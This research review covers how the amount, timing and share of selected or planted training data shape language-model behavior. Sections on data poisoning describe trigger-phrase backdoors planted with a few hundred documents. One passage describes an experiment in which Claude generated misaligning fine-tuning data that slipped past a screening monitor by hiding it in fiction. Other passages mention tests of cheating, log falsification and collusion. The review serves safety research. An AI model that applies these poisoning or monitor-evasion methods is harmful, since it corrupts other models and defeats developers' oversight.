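The preference training used general examples of helpful answers and reduced refusals as a side effect. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 34.8 | 50.7 |

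The position of the data in training evidently matters here, even when the amount stays the same. But the result applies to the last billion tokens before fine-tuning, so it gives little evidence about the difference between starting after 20% and after 60% of a long run.

In the main experiment, each of six copies of the model received 500 million tokens of one kind of text. After fine-tuning, the copy with safety text and the copy with ordinary web text differed by about one percentage point on refusals, ability and instruction following, and the safety copy was never ahead. Testing only at that stage would have missed the larger difference that appeared during preference training, when refusals fell by an average of 32 points in the web copy and 24 in the safety copy.

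Reinforcement learning produced the same difference. Lu and colleagues rewarded both models for correctly computing greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to safety. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 17 points in the web copy and 6 points in the safety copy. In terms of the formula, the dose barely changed the starting point and mainly changed how much later training moved the model from it.

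The team also varied the dose by inserting the same 500 million tokens of safety text at later points in pretraining, so that the safety text was smaller relative to everything before it.

| Training before the safety text | Safety text relative to earlier training | Refusal protected, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

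The last column shows how much more refusal the web copy lost than the safety copy. The middle figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three repeats, so it may be indistinguishable from zero. The absolute amount of safety text was the same in every row, but its effect still faded. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for trigger phrases, where the effect depended on the number of documents rather than their share.

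A model trained on 4 trillion tokens differs from one trained on 49 billion in other ways besides the relative size of the dose, so the team also ran tests that all started from the 49-billion-token model and used less safety text. Training on 50 million tokens of safety text, about 0.1% of earlier training, still gave clear protection, while 5 million gave almost none. Both series suggest that the effect needs a dose of roughly 0.1% to 1% of earlier training, but each included only three doses, too few to show the curve's shape.

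The protected behavior was refusal in general, since the safety-trained copy also refused harmless requests more often. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were. Average ability fell by 0.9 points.

The copy most relevant to value scores was trained on text about norms, including OpenAI's Model Spec, discussions of AI alignment and surveys of people's values. It gained no consistent protection, even though this text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text did. A high score for discussing good values may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a document protects a particular behavior from later training.

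### Stories about AI after reasoning training

In OpenAI's midtraining study, most of the effect of the midtraining data had disappeared by the end of training. Two models trained on about 340 million tokens (230,000 documents) of stories about aligned or misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the stories' effect.

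The models still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions like those in the stories. The gap was smaller on the textbook questions, which had no matching stories. During reinforcement learning, the aligned-story and untreated models' scores stayed level or slipped slightly, while the misaligned-story model improved at first and then got worse.

Seven further tests used ordinary conversation or written scenarios without tools. They covered areas including compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and willingness to remove safety checks. The two story-trained models scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned-story model did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned-story model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

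Results were mixed on tasks where the models acted as agents. Some of these tasks measure covert rule-breaking, and others are impossible coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The aligned-story model behaved best on tests of log falsification and collusion with other agents, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents.

OpenAI warns that 340 million tokens may have been too little to produce the desired dispositions. The stage consisted entirely of these stories, so their share of it could not have been higher. The total was about two thirds of the smaller dose used by Tice and colleagues, which had a large effect on their base model. But a larger and more extensively trained model may need more text, particularly if the effect has to survive reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI tested only one dose, it could not tell whether the curve is flat or rises at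 higher doses. OpenAI also suggests that other kinds of document might work better, or that inserting the text earlier might make the effect last longer.

### Recognition, salience or wash-out

The entanglement experiments suggest that such results may occur because examples of bad behavior help a model recognize it, which lets later training suppress it more precisely. This would explain the preference-training results for 4chan text, and perhaps the reversal that Tice and colleagues saw with misaligned documents spread throughout training. But adding the same kind of document late made their assistants more misaligned than the untreated one, so the timing or concentration of the bad examples must matter too.

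OpenAI proposes a looser version of the idea, in which either kind of story makes AI misbehavior more salient to the model, so that reinforcement learning could then teach good conduct from fewer examples. In support, both models trained on stories did at least as well as the one trained without them on all seven conversational tests, and scores on six of the seven improved during reinforcement learning. Salience would also explain why the moral of the stories made so little difference.

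The untreated model is a poor control for this hypothesis because it did not go through the stage at all. A fourth model trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would show whether the subject mattered or whether any extra training would have helped. OpenAI also did not control for the possibility that the stories made the models better at detecting tests, which would raise test scores without improving behavior elsewhere.

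The simplest explanation for the vanished differences is that later training removes them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning. It compares two ways of using the same ordinary data to preserve a model's general ability. The model kept the trait being trained when the researchers mixed this data in from the start, but the trait weakened when they added the data afterwards. The two results come from separate runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

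The effect of training documents can also survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about its constitution and then applied reinforcement learning. Throughout that training, the model behaved better than one trained without the documents, and its behavior continued to improve. The reward targeted harmlessness, so it favored much the same conduct as the documents. OpenAI's rewards concerned mathematics, code and reasoning, and did not similarly reinforce what the stories had taught. This difference may explain why the results disagree, but that is unproven because the documents and tests also differed.

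It is just as hard to predict how later training will change habits learned during fine-tuning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked such habits in the Tülu 3 models through preference training and reinforcement learning. Some became stronger and some weaker, but they generally did not disappear, and the researchers found no simple rule that predicted which habits would strengthen and which would weaken.

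### When the reward is neutral

Baines and colleagues used a fictional shipping office to study reinforcement learning whose reward favors neither disposition. The charter and the lowest price agreed in the practice problems, so a model could earn full reward by following either. The team compared supervised examples with reinforcement learning on these problems, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained the base model on 190 million tokens of charter documents, then added the resulting parameter change to the public assistant version.

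After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on charter documents picked the charter's crew 34 percentage points more often than the control model when the charter and price conflicted. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, its lead was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing had a moderate lead before reinforcement learning, and that lead shrank slightly over 256 training steps.

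In its written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used its rules to narrow the options, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had lost some of the rules or retained them without applying them. Either way, it kept much of its knowledge of the charter after its disposition changed. Comparing prices is simpler than applying a charter with several rules, which may be why a neutral reward favored it.

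Later training that teaches the wanted behavior directly can make the dose irrelevant to that behavior. In another experiment, every practice example favored the charter over the cheapest crew, but the examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. The control model and the model trained on charter documents both followed those five rules almost perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter one.

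Research on reasoning ability has found a similar narrowing. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included some difficult problems but not many, and added only a modest improvement when it had included more. Models that saw more difficult problems in pretraining still performed better after reinforcement learning, but their lead over models that saw a moderate number shrank.

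To learn what a pretraining dose contributes, a developer should therefore test behaviors that post-training does not teach. In the shipping office, testing only the five practiced rules would have shown no benefit from 190 million tokens of documents.

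## When a few hundred or a few thousand documents are enough

Most of the doses so far have ranged from tens of millions of tokens to several billion. Other experiments have changed a model with less than half a million tokens. Many of these are studies of data poisoning, in which an outsider plants documents in a training corpus to make the model misbehave. An attacker wants the smallest dose that works, so poisoning researchers have tested small doses, for which studies of value-selected text provide few data points.

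### A count that holds as the corpus grows

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, so the smallest models trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. For the two smaller sizes, the team also trained models on half as much and twice as much ordinary text.

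The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish through each corpus. A model that picks up the pattern writes normally until the phrase appears and then produces gibberish. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 as success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise passed 200 at every model size.

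The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which make up a smaller share of the training text as the corpus grows. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may partly offset this dilution. But that can't fully explain why dilution has so little effect, because changing the amount of ordinary text fourfold at a fixed model size also made little difference.

In a second set of experiments, the team taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The planted share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of planted samples. The model needed somewhat more of them when many fell into the same batch, the group of texts used for a single parameter update. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behavior, which would make extra samples within one update partly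 redundant.

Fine-tuning gave much the same picture. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the language switch with a success rate above 80% from somewhere between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. For b planted examples in a dataset of n, the team fitted this formula:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Solving it for b shows that increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the count needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The formula for the pretraining experiments leaves out n. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the result is reliable only within the range they tested.

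### Which effects survive post-training

A trigger that works in a base model may not work in an assistant. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models to answer German questions in English, about 100 examples cut the trigger's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in the pretrained model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) lists their study among those whose effects survive post-training, but their results suggest otherwise.

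Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested survival directly. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, consisted of planted conversations. Each model then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. The team tried to teach four behaviors:

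- writing gibberish after a trigger, which survived post-training;
- repeating the prompt back after a trigger, which also survived, most clearly in models with more than a billion parameters;
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger, which did not measurably survive;
- favoring one side of a comparison, such as one printer brand over another, with no trigger at all, which survived.

Zhang and colleagues tested lower doses only for the gibberish behavior. It persisted clearly at 0.001% of the training text, about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the threshold lay between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000. The two teams' results therefore roughly agree on the number of tokens required, though their documents and tests differed. All of Zhang and colleagues' models trained on the same amount of text, so their results alone can't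 show whether the effect depends on the number of such tokens or on their share of the training text.

The comparisons come closest to values because they affect every user without a trigger. There were 50 about products and 50 about facts, such as which of two rivers is longer. If one model trained on all of them in equal amounts, there were about a million tokens for each comparison, more than twice as much text as in the 250 documents. The true minimum may be far lower, since nobody tested a smaller amount. The test was also undemanding, because it used new wordings of comparisons from the training data and checked only which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability.

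### Small collections about values

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tried to change the values of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by fine-tuning them on 80 questions with answers by a professional writer. The answers ran from 40 to 340 words each, so they totaled less than 28,000 words. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted topics on which the models had done badly.

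Human raters scored how well each text matched a written position on each of eight topics, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the original models on all eight, and the improvement grew with model size, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. After fine-tuning, most of the largest model's ability scores were within 1% of the original's. A control model trained on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia had toxicity scores between those of the original and the fine-tuned models, so part of the drop in toxicity came from training on well-written text.

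The test questions had the same format as the training questions and covered only the topics where GPT-3 had been weak, so PALMS shows little about how far the change spread to other formats and topics. GPT-3 had been trained only to continue text, and Solaiman and Dennison did not test whether the change would survive further training.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* used documents instead of questions and answers, and did test the effect of further training. A language model wrote reports and policy papers from a template that linked concern for animals with good results and with being a helpful, harmless and honest AI assistant. The paper gives the number of documents variously as 2,500, 2,700 and 3,000. The researchers trained one copy of a Llama 3.1 model on these documents and another on about as many question-and-answer pairs in which an AI responds compassionately. They then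 trained both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

The table gives percentage scores on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals. Another language model marked the answers, and the paper doesn't compare these marks with those of human experts.

| Ordinary instruction examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
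| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The lead of the model trained on the documents shrank from 36 points to 6, and then to a difference that chance could easily explain. The other model's score rose over the same period, probably because ordinary instruction examples make a model better at answering questions in general.

The 36-point lead doesn't isolate the effect of using documents, because the model trained on documents learned from about 5.1 million tokens on compassion and the other model from only 190,000. A fairer comparison in the same paper used a control model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%, a lead of about 11 points.

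The animal documents never mentioned humans, yet they also raised scores on a 15-question test that was mostly about compassion toward people. The model's lead over the urban-density control on this test remained statistically significant after instruction tuning. The paper doesn't correct for its many comparisons, so this result needs replication, but it suggests that a few thousand documents can teach a model something broader than their subject.

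Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their aligned documents largely persisted through post-training, whereas the effect in *Alignment midtraining for animals* faded. That paper suggests that the order of training explains the difference, because its model had already learned to follow instructions before training on the documents. The amount of text might also explain it, since even the smaller amount Tice and colleagues used was about a hundred times larger. The effect also faded in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), where synthetic documents and fine-tuning made a model lie less often on factual questions, but the rate returned almost to its original level after reinforcement learning based on a constitution.

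### When a document's score misses its effect

Selecting documents by score assumes that a scorer can judge a document's effect by reading it. Two results from late 2026 show how this assumption can fail.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, instructed Claude to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practice against the monitor. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play, so a count of bad text based on the monitor would have been zero.

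Claude was searching for the monitor's blind spots, so the experiment doesn't show how common such documents are in ordinary web text. But choosing documents by score can also find blind spots. A developer who generates many stories about AI and keeps those with the highest scores will keep some good ones and some that the scorer has misjudged. The misjudged stories may matter more as selection gets stricter.

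In the other study, the effect of a document depended on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a special name. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up traits from such data. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The team then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the special name appeared and never otherwise.

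In the first dataset, the task and the name always appear together, so nothing tells the model which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it attributes the trait to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The extra lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, where L is the fraction of the trait that the model learns:

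L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p is the number of examples that carry the trait, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the trait-carrying ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how hard it is for training to change the response to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, 5,000 trait-carrying examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76. With only 100 trait-carrying examples, L stays around 0.06 no matter how much clean data the developer adds.

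The experimental results roughly followed the formula. At a fixed total of 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples carried the trait, and fell to zero at both extremes. With 100,000 clean examples, the model needed at least about 500 trait-carrying examples to learn the trait. Replacing the clean lists with unrelated instructions removed the effect. The formula doesn't explain every result, since another small model learned the trait from 50,000 trait-carrying examples with no clean data.

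The effect also appeared with misbehavior. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on a task, each with an instruction to cheat. When unrelated questions came with that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 15.7% when four fifths of the dataset consisted of honest answers without the instruction. Apart from a small image classifier, the study only fine-tuned two small language models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

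Labels may work for a similar reason, since a marker that appears only on bad documents gives the model the same kind of contrast. If the bad documents share another feature, such as a source or a format, the model could tie the behavior to that feature without anyone intending it.

### Why so little text can suffice

The table compares the small doses. The third column gives their share of the training stage in which they appeared.

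| Study | Treated text | Share of stage | What changed | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | Gibberish after a trigger | Not tested for gibberish |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Gibberish after a trigger | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 0.1% | Preferences in specific comparisons | Persisted |
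| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | About 2,700 documents, 5 million tokens | 100% | Compassion toward animals | Lead gone after 5,000 examples |
| Solaiman and Dennison | 80 short texts | 100% | Answers on eight sensitive topics | Not tested |

Only the first three rows show a small share of the data having an effect. The collections about values were small in absolute terms but made up all of the last training stage.

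A narrow target probably helps the trigger experiments, since the model needs to learn only one link, between a phrase and a response. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. A million tokens were enough to train a model to produce gibberish, while 100 million failed to produce lasting compliance with harmful requests. But safety training could also explain the difference, because it directly opposes that compliance, while nothing in ordinary post-training opposes gibberish after a rare phrase. The compassion documents and PALMS had broader targets and still worked, at least until further training.

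A lack of competing text explains more. Souly and colleagues' trigger phrase appears almost nowhere outside the planted documents, so nearly all the text showing what follows the phrase comes from those documents. Adding billions of ordinary tokens reduces the planted documents' share of the corpus but not their share of the text containing the trigger. Documents meant to teach a disposition such as honesty do face competition, because ordinary text is full of situations in which people and machines tell the truth or lie. The direct test would be to add documents in which normal text follows the trigger, but none of these experiments does that.

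The preferences about products and facts show that planted text can work even when other text competes with it. The web has plenty of text about printers and rivers, but a million planted tokens on one comparison may well outnumber what the web has on that comparison. The numbers experiment of Clarke and colleagues also shows that text on the same task but without the trigger can strengthen the trait rather than compete with it, by making clear what the trait depends on.

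Late placement matters less for triggers. Souly and colleagues planted their 250 documents throughout training. They also took copies of one model from about 25%, 50% and 99% of the way through training and gave each the same planted text at the same learning rate. Every copy learned the language switch within four batches, but ordinary training afterwards slowly weakened it. In their fine-tuning experiments, planted examples at the start had almost no effect once enough clean ones had followed.

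The compassion documents may have had to come last to work, since their advantage faded once the model was trained on ordinary examples afterward. The documents that Tice and colleagues added late in training also lost part of their effect during post-training.

Dense content also helps. Every compassion document made much the same connection, and the documents repeated phrases more than the question-and-answer pairs did. Web pages with high value scores are rarely so concentrated. The details of the text mattered too. The trained model scored 46.7% on the animal test when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents, compared with 37.3% and 38.4% when two other language models wrote them from the same template. This gap of about nine points comes from single runs, but it is nearly as large as the 11-point gap between documents about animals and documents about cities.

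Density here has to mean how much the data influences the model, rather than what is visible in it. The lists of numbers contained no German, and the fine-tuning data in the experiment by Balcells Obeso and colleagues looked harmless to the monitor.

Finally, several of the tests stayed close to the training data. PALMS used similar questions on the same topics, and Zhang and colleagues asked about the same pairs of products. The form of the training data may matter as much as its subject. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Vetter and colleagues, who traced features of misaligned personas back to pretraining documents. A question-and-answer structure, or phrasing typical of a language model, seemed important for those features to carry over into misaligned behavior.

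But small datasets sometimes change behavior in situations unlike those in the data. Anthropic reports that a small set of chats in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas reduced agentic misalignment to zero in tests where the AI itself faces the choice. The compassion documents also changed answers about people, which is a milder case of the same effect. So testing on situations close to the data makes a small dataset look more effective than it would elsewhere, but that doesn't explain all of the results from small datasets.

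### Counting documents or measuring their share

Whether count or share is the better measure depends largely on competing text. Suppose n added documents show the wanted behavior in some situation. The original corpus has N documents, and a fraction r of them show other behavior in the same situation. The added documents' share of the relevant text is then:

relevant share = n / (n + rN)

For a unique trigger phrase, r is zero and the relevant share is 100% whatever the size of the corpus. The model only needs enough examples to learn the link, so the number of examples is the natural measure. For a disposition, r is above zero and the competing text grows with the corpus. If one document in 100,000 shows an AI misusing its power, a corpus of 500 million documents has 5,000 such documents. If 250 documents about well-behaved AI were added, they would make up about 5% of the relevant text.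 It would take 5,000 to match the competing documents, and 50,000 in a corpus ten times larger.

This is only a rough guide, because models don't simply imitate the most common example, and later documents can influence them more than earlier ones. Still, it fits several of the results. Pretraining text contains many examples of requests being answered, which may be why Lu and colleagues' safety text protected refusals less when more training came before it. No other text described Baines and colleagues' fictional charter, so the number of documents about it should matter, and the charter's effect did grow with the number of tokens when their share of the training data stayed constant.

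*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* concludes that its attack is an exception among poisoning attacks because it depends on the percentage of planted examples rather than their count. In its fine-tuning experiments, 2,000 planted examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, both 40% planted. That result alone could also mean that the effect had already leveled off by 2,000 planted examples. But the study by Clarke and colleagues confirms that neither the count nor the percentage is always enough to predict the effect. The same 5,000 examples produced either no German or mostly German depending on the clean data, and the same percentage worked in a large dataset but failed in a small one.

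Three training runs could begin to show whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus matters for a value such as honesty. The first would add a fixed number of documents to a small corpus, the second would add the same number to a corpus ten times as large, and the third would add ten times as many to the large corpus. If the effect depends on number, the second run should match the first. If it depends on share, the second should show a weaker effect and the third should match the first. The first run would need few enough documents that adding more would still strengthen the effect. The experiments by Lu and colleagues come closest to the comparison between the first two runs, but they measured how well refusals survived later training.

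The distinction also affects what a developer should look for after filtering. Billions of leftover tokens of mixed bad conduct compete with many more examples of good conduct, so their share of the corpus is a reasonable first measure of the risk. But almost nothing competes with a few hundred leftover documents that share a rare phrase or format, and the corpus's average quality doesn't reveal them.

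## Why a curve levels off, jumps or turns back, and how to tell

Documents about well-behaved AI, at 1% of all tokens, lowered the misalignment rate of Tice and colleagues' base model from 45% to 9%. A developer who can afford only half that dose would like to know what rate to expect, but two results don't determine it. At least three simple curves pass through both points. With the dose d in percent, they are:

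- a straight line, 45 − 36d;
- an exponential that approaches a floor of 5%, written 5 + 40 · 10^(−d);
- a step, with a rate of 45% below some dose (here 0.2%) and 9% above it.

The table gives the misalignment rate that each curve predicts, in percent.

| Dose | Line | Exponential | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.01% | 45 | 44 | 45 |
| 0.03% | 44 | 42 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 41 | 37 | 45 |
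| 0.3% | 34 | 25 | 9 |
| 0.5% | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| 1% | 9 | 9 | 9 |

To get below 20% in a run of 550 billion tokens, the developer would need about 3.8 billion synthetic tokens if the curve is a line, 2.3 billion if it is an exponential, and 1.1 billion if it is a step. A curve that reverses also fits, such as one that dips to 3% at half the dose and climbs back to 9%.

The team's smaller doses don't settle the matter, because the models received them late in training and their results belong to a different curve.

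### Mixing laws and diminishing returns

The best-tested formula for a curve that levels off comes from research on mixing data sources, and it describes loss, not behavior. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of computer code and web pages, with code making up between 25% and 75%. On held-out text from either source, the loss followed

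L(r) = c + k · e^(tr)

Here r is that source's share of the training data, c is the loss that no mixture can remove, k is the size of the removable part, and t is a negative number that sets how fast this part shrinks as r grows. Each additional percentage point of share removes the same fraction of the removable loss that remains, so returns diminish from the start, with no threshold.

With more than two sources, the exponent becomes a weighted sum of all their shares. A weight is negative when text from one source helps the model predict text from another, and positive when it hurts. The team fitted this version to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages, then used it to predict the loss on 8 others. The average error on code was 0.037, compared with 0.876 for guessing the middle of the observed range.

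A good fit is weak evidence that the formula is right, though. A version with a separate exponential for each source predicted the loss on code slightly better, with an error of 0.031. Ye and colleagues point out that many formulas predict well here because shares lie between 0 and 1, so predicting a new mixture only means interpolating between old ones. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) has since proposed a different law, which picked better mixtures in all four of its test settings. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) argues that the original law needs an added term to extrapolate to larger models.

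Doses of value-selected data are also much smaller than the nonzero shares tested in the experiments with two and three sources. The smallest of those shares was 12.5%, while the main experiments with documents about AI used 1% or less.

The same formula can produce a curve that turns back. Suppose an evaluator averages two tests, giving weight s to the first and 1 − s to the second. Chosen text lowers the loss on the first test and, by displacing other text, raises it on the second:

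total(r) = s(c₁ + k₁e^(−ar)) + (1 − s)(c₂ + k₂e^(br))

If the chosen text helps more than it hurts at first, the total falls to a minimum and then rises. The minimum lies at

r* = ln[s·k₁·a / ((1 − s)·k₂·b)] / (a + b)

The best dose therefore depends on both the data and s, the evaluator's choice of weights, so two teams with identical models could disagree about it. But displacement can't explain the reversal that Kenneth Li and colleagues found with forum text, because they kept the amount of clean text constant.

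### From loss to behavior

Predicting dispositions from a mixing law requires a second formula that links loss to behavior. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes it misbehave broadly, hints at the form this formula may take. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) fine-tuned models such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment on other subjects rose logarithmically as the loss on the training data fell, with some fluctuations.

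The choice of link can change the shape of the whole curve. If a behavior changed in proportion to the loss, it would level off as the exponential does. If it followed the logarithm of the removable part of the loss, the two functions would cancel, since

ln(L − c) = ln k + t·r

This is a straight line in r, so the same mixing law is compatible with both a behavior curve that flattens and one that doesn't. We can't use the fine-tuning result to decide between them, because it relates behavior to loss during training on one dataset, not to that dataset's share of a mixture.

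The test can also affect the curve's shape. In a two-option scenario, the model's probability of preferring the misaligned option can fall steadily, but its choice changes only when that probability drops below one half. If most scenarios cross that threshold at about the same dose, the misalignment rate drops suddenly even though the probabilities changed smoothly, whereas widely different doses produce a gradual change. Researchers can check for this by reporting the average probability of the misaligned option alongside the rate.

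### Thresholds from limited capacity

Some jumps are real, not artifacts of the test. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a mix of made-up biographies and educational web pages, then counted how many of the biographical facts it could recall. Each biography gave five facts about a person, such as birth city and employer, and was worded differently each time it appeared.

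A 70-million-parameter model trained on a mixture with 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing from them when they made up 25% or less of the text. Above 30%, its accuracy climbed steadily. A 410-million-parameter model trained with four times as many biographies stayed near zero accuracy until they made up more than 30% of the text, and reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. The jump also appeared in the loss, which rules out the kind of artifact just described.

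Longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the text, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after it trained on 16 times as much text, by which point each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. In this experiment, accuracy depended on the biographies' share of the text rather than on how many times each one appeared.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. A model of size M can store only so much, so training fills the space with whatever lowers the total loss most per unit stored. Suppose the loss on web text falls with model size as C + A/M^α. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1). If the biographies make up a share r of the training text, and each fact accounts for a fraction p of the biography text, storing the facts becomes worthwhile when

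r·p / (1 − r) > αA / M^(α+1)

Below this point, an ideal model uses all its capacity for web text, while above it, the model gives capacity to the facts first until it has stored them all. The formula also implies that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with model size as 1/M^(α+1). The team predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

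The formula implies that a model can learn more biographies when some are discarded, and the experiments confirmed this. Discarding half the biographies doubles p for the rest if biographies still make up the same share of the text. When the team trained the 410-million-parameter model on a random half of the biographies, accuracy over the full set rose from near zero to 37%. When the team kept 62.5% of them, each one was still too rare, and accuracy stayed near zero.

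This doesn't mean a developer should repeat a few documents about good conduct instead of collecting many. Each biography contains unique facts that the model has to store separately, whereas documents meant to teach a disposition should all teach the same thing.

That difference suggests that any capacity threshold for dispositions is at a much lower share. At a share of 30%, each of the 320,000 biographies made up about one millionth of the training text. If the synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues taught one common pattern, that pattern appeared in 1% of the text, about ten thousand times the share of a single biography, and their model was a hundred times larger. A capacity limit is therefore unlikely to have limited their result. It might still matter for a disposition with many separate rules. Baines and colleagues' charter had seven, and their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters,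 learned nothing from a dose that worked on larger models. But it might instead have failed because it couldn't apply the charter.

Gu and colleagues found similar jumps on a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line between two points. They have not tested dispositions. Their proof also assumes that the two data sources contain no overlapping information. Ordinary web text contains many examples of honest and dishonest conduct, so a theory for dispositions would have to drop that assumption. An experiment on dispositions would need to vary both model size and the share of value-selected data, then check whether the critical share falls as models grow in the way the formula predicts.

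The overall curve may look smooth even if individual lessons have thresholds. The team expects jumps to be less visible when a dataset mixes material of varying difficulty, because each piece then has its own threshold. Documents chosen by value score would be such a mixture, so the share of lessons learned would rise gradually as the dose passed each threshold.

### How often a connection has to appear

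Frequency also seems to affect how a model represents what it has learned. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) covers about two dozen kinds of fact, such as countries' capitals. For some kinds, a single linear transformation turns the model's internal activity for any subject ("France") into its activity for the matching answer ("Paris"). Researchers can use this transformation to change the model's answer, much as Kenneth Li and colleagues steered their models away from toxic text.

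The transformation worked almost perfectly once the subjects and answers of a given kind had appeared together often enough. The average needed was about 1,000 joint appearances for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the OLMo models, this threshold was the same early and late in pretraining, so it did not depend on the stage of training. Smaller models seemed to need more joint appearances, but this is tentative because only three models were tested.

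These thresholds are correlations, because Merullo and colleagues counted how often facts appeared in existing training data and didn't add or remove any. A model can also know facts without representing them linearly. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although star and constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average and the linear transformation worked in 44% of cases. A linear representation may therefore be a better sign of how easily developers can steer a behavior than of whether the behavior occurs.

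The team left non-factual associations for future work because they are hard to count. Models associate pilots with men, for example, but text doesn't pair "pilot" with "man" the way it pairs "France" with "Paris". Examples of honesty are hard to count for the same reason. A researcher would first have to decide what counts as one appearance, perhaps a passage in which an AI could gain by deceiving someone but doesn't. They would then add such passages in several different amounts and measure when a usable direction forms.

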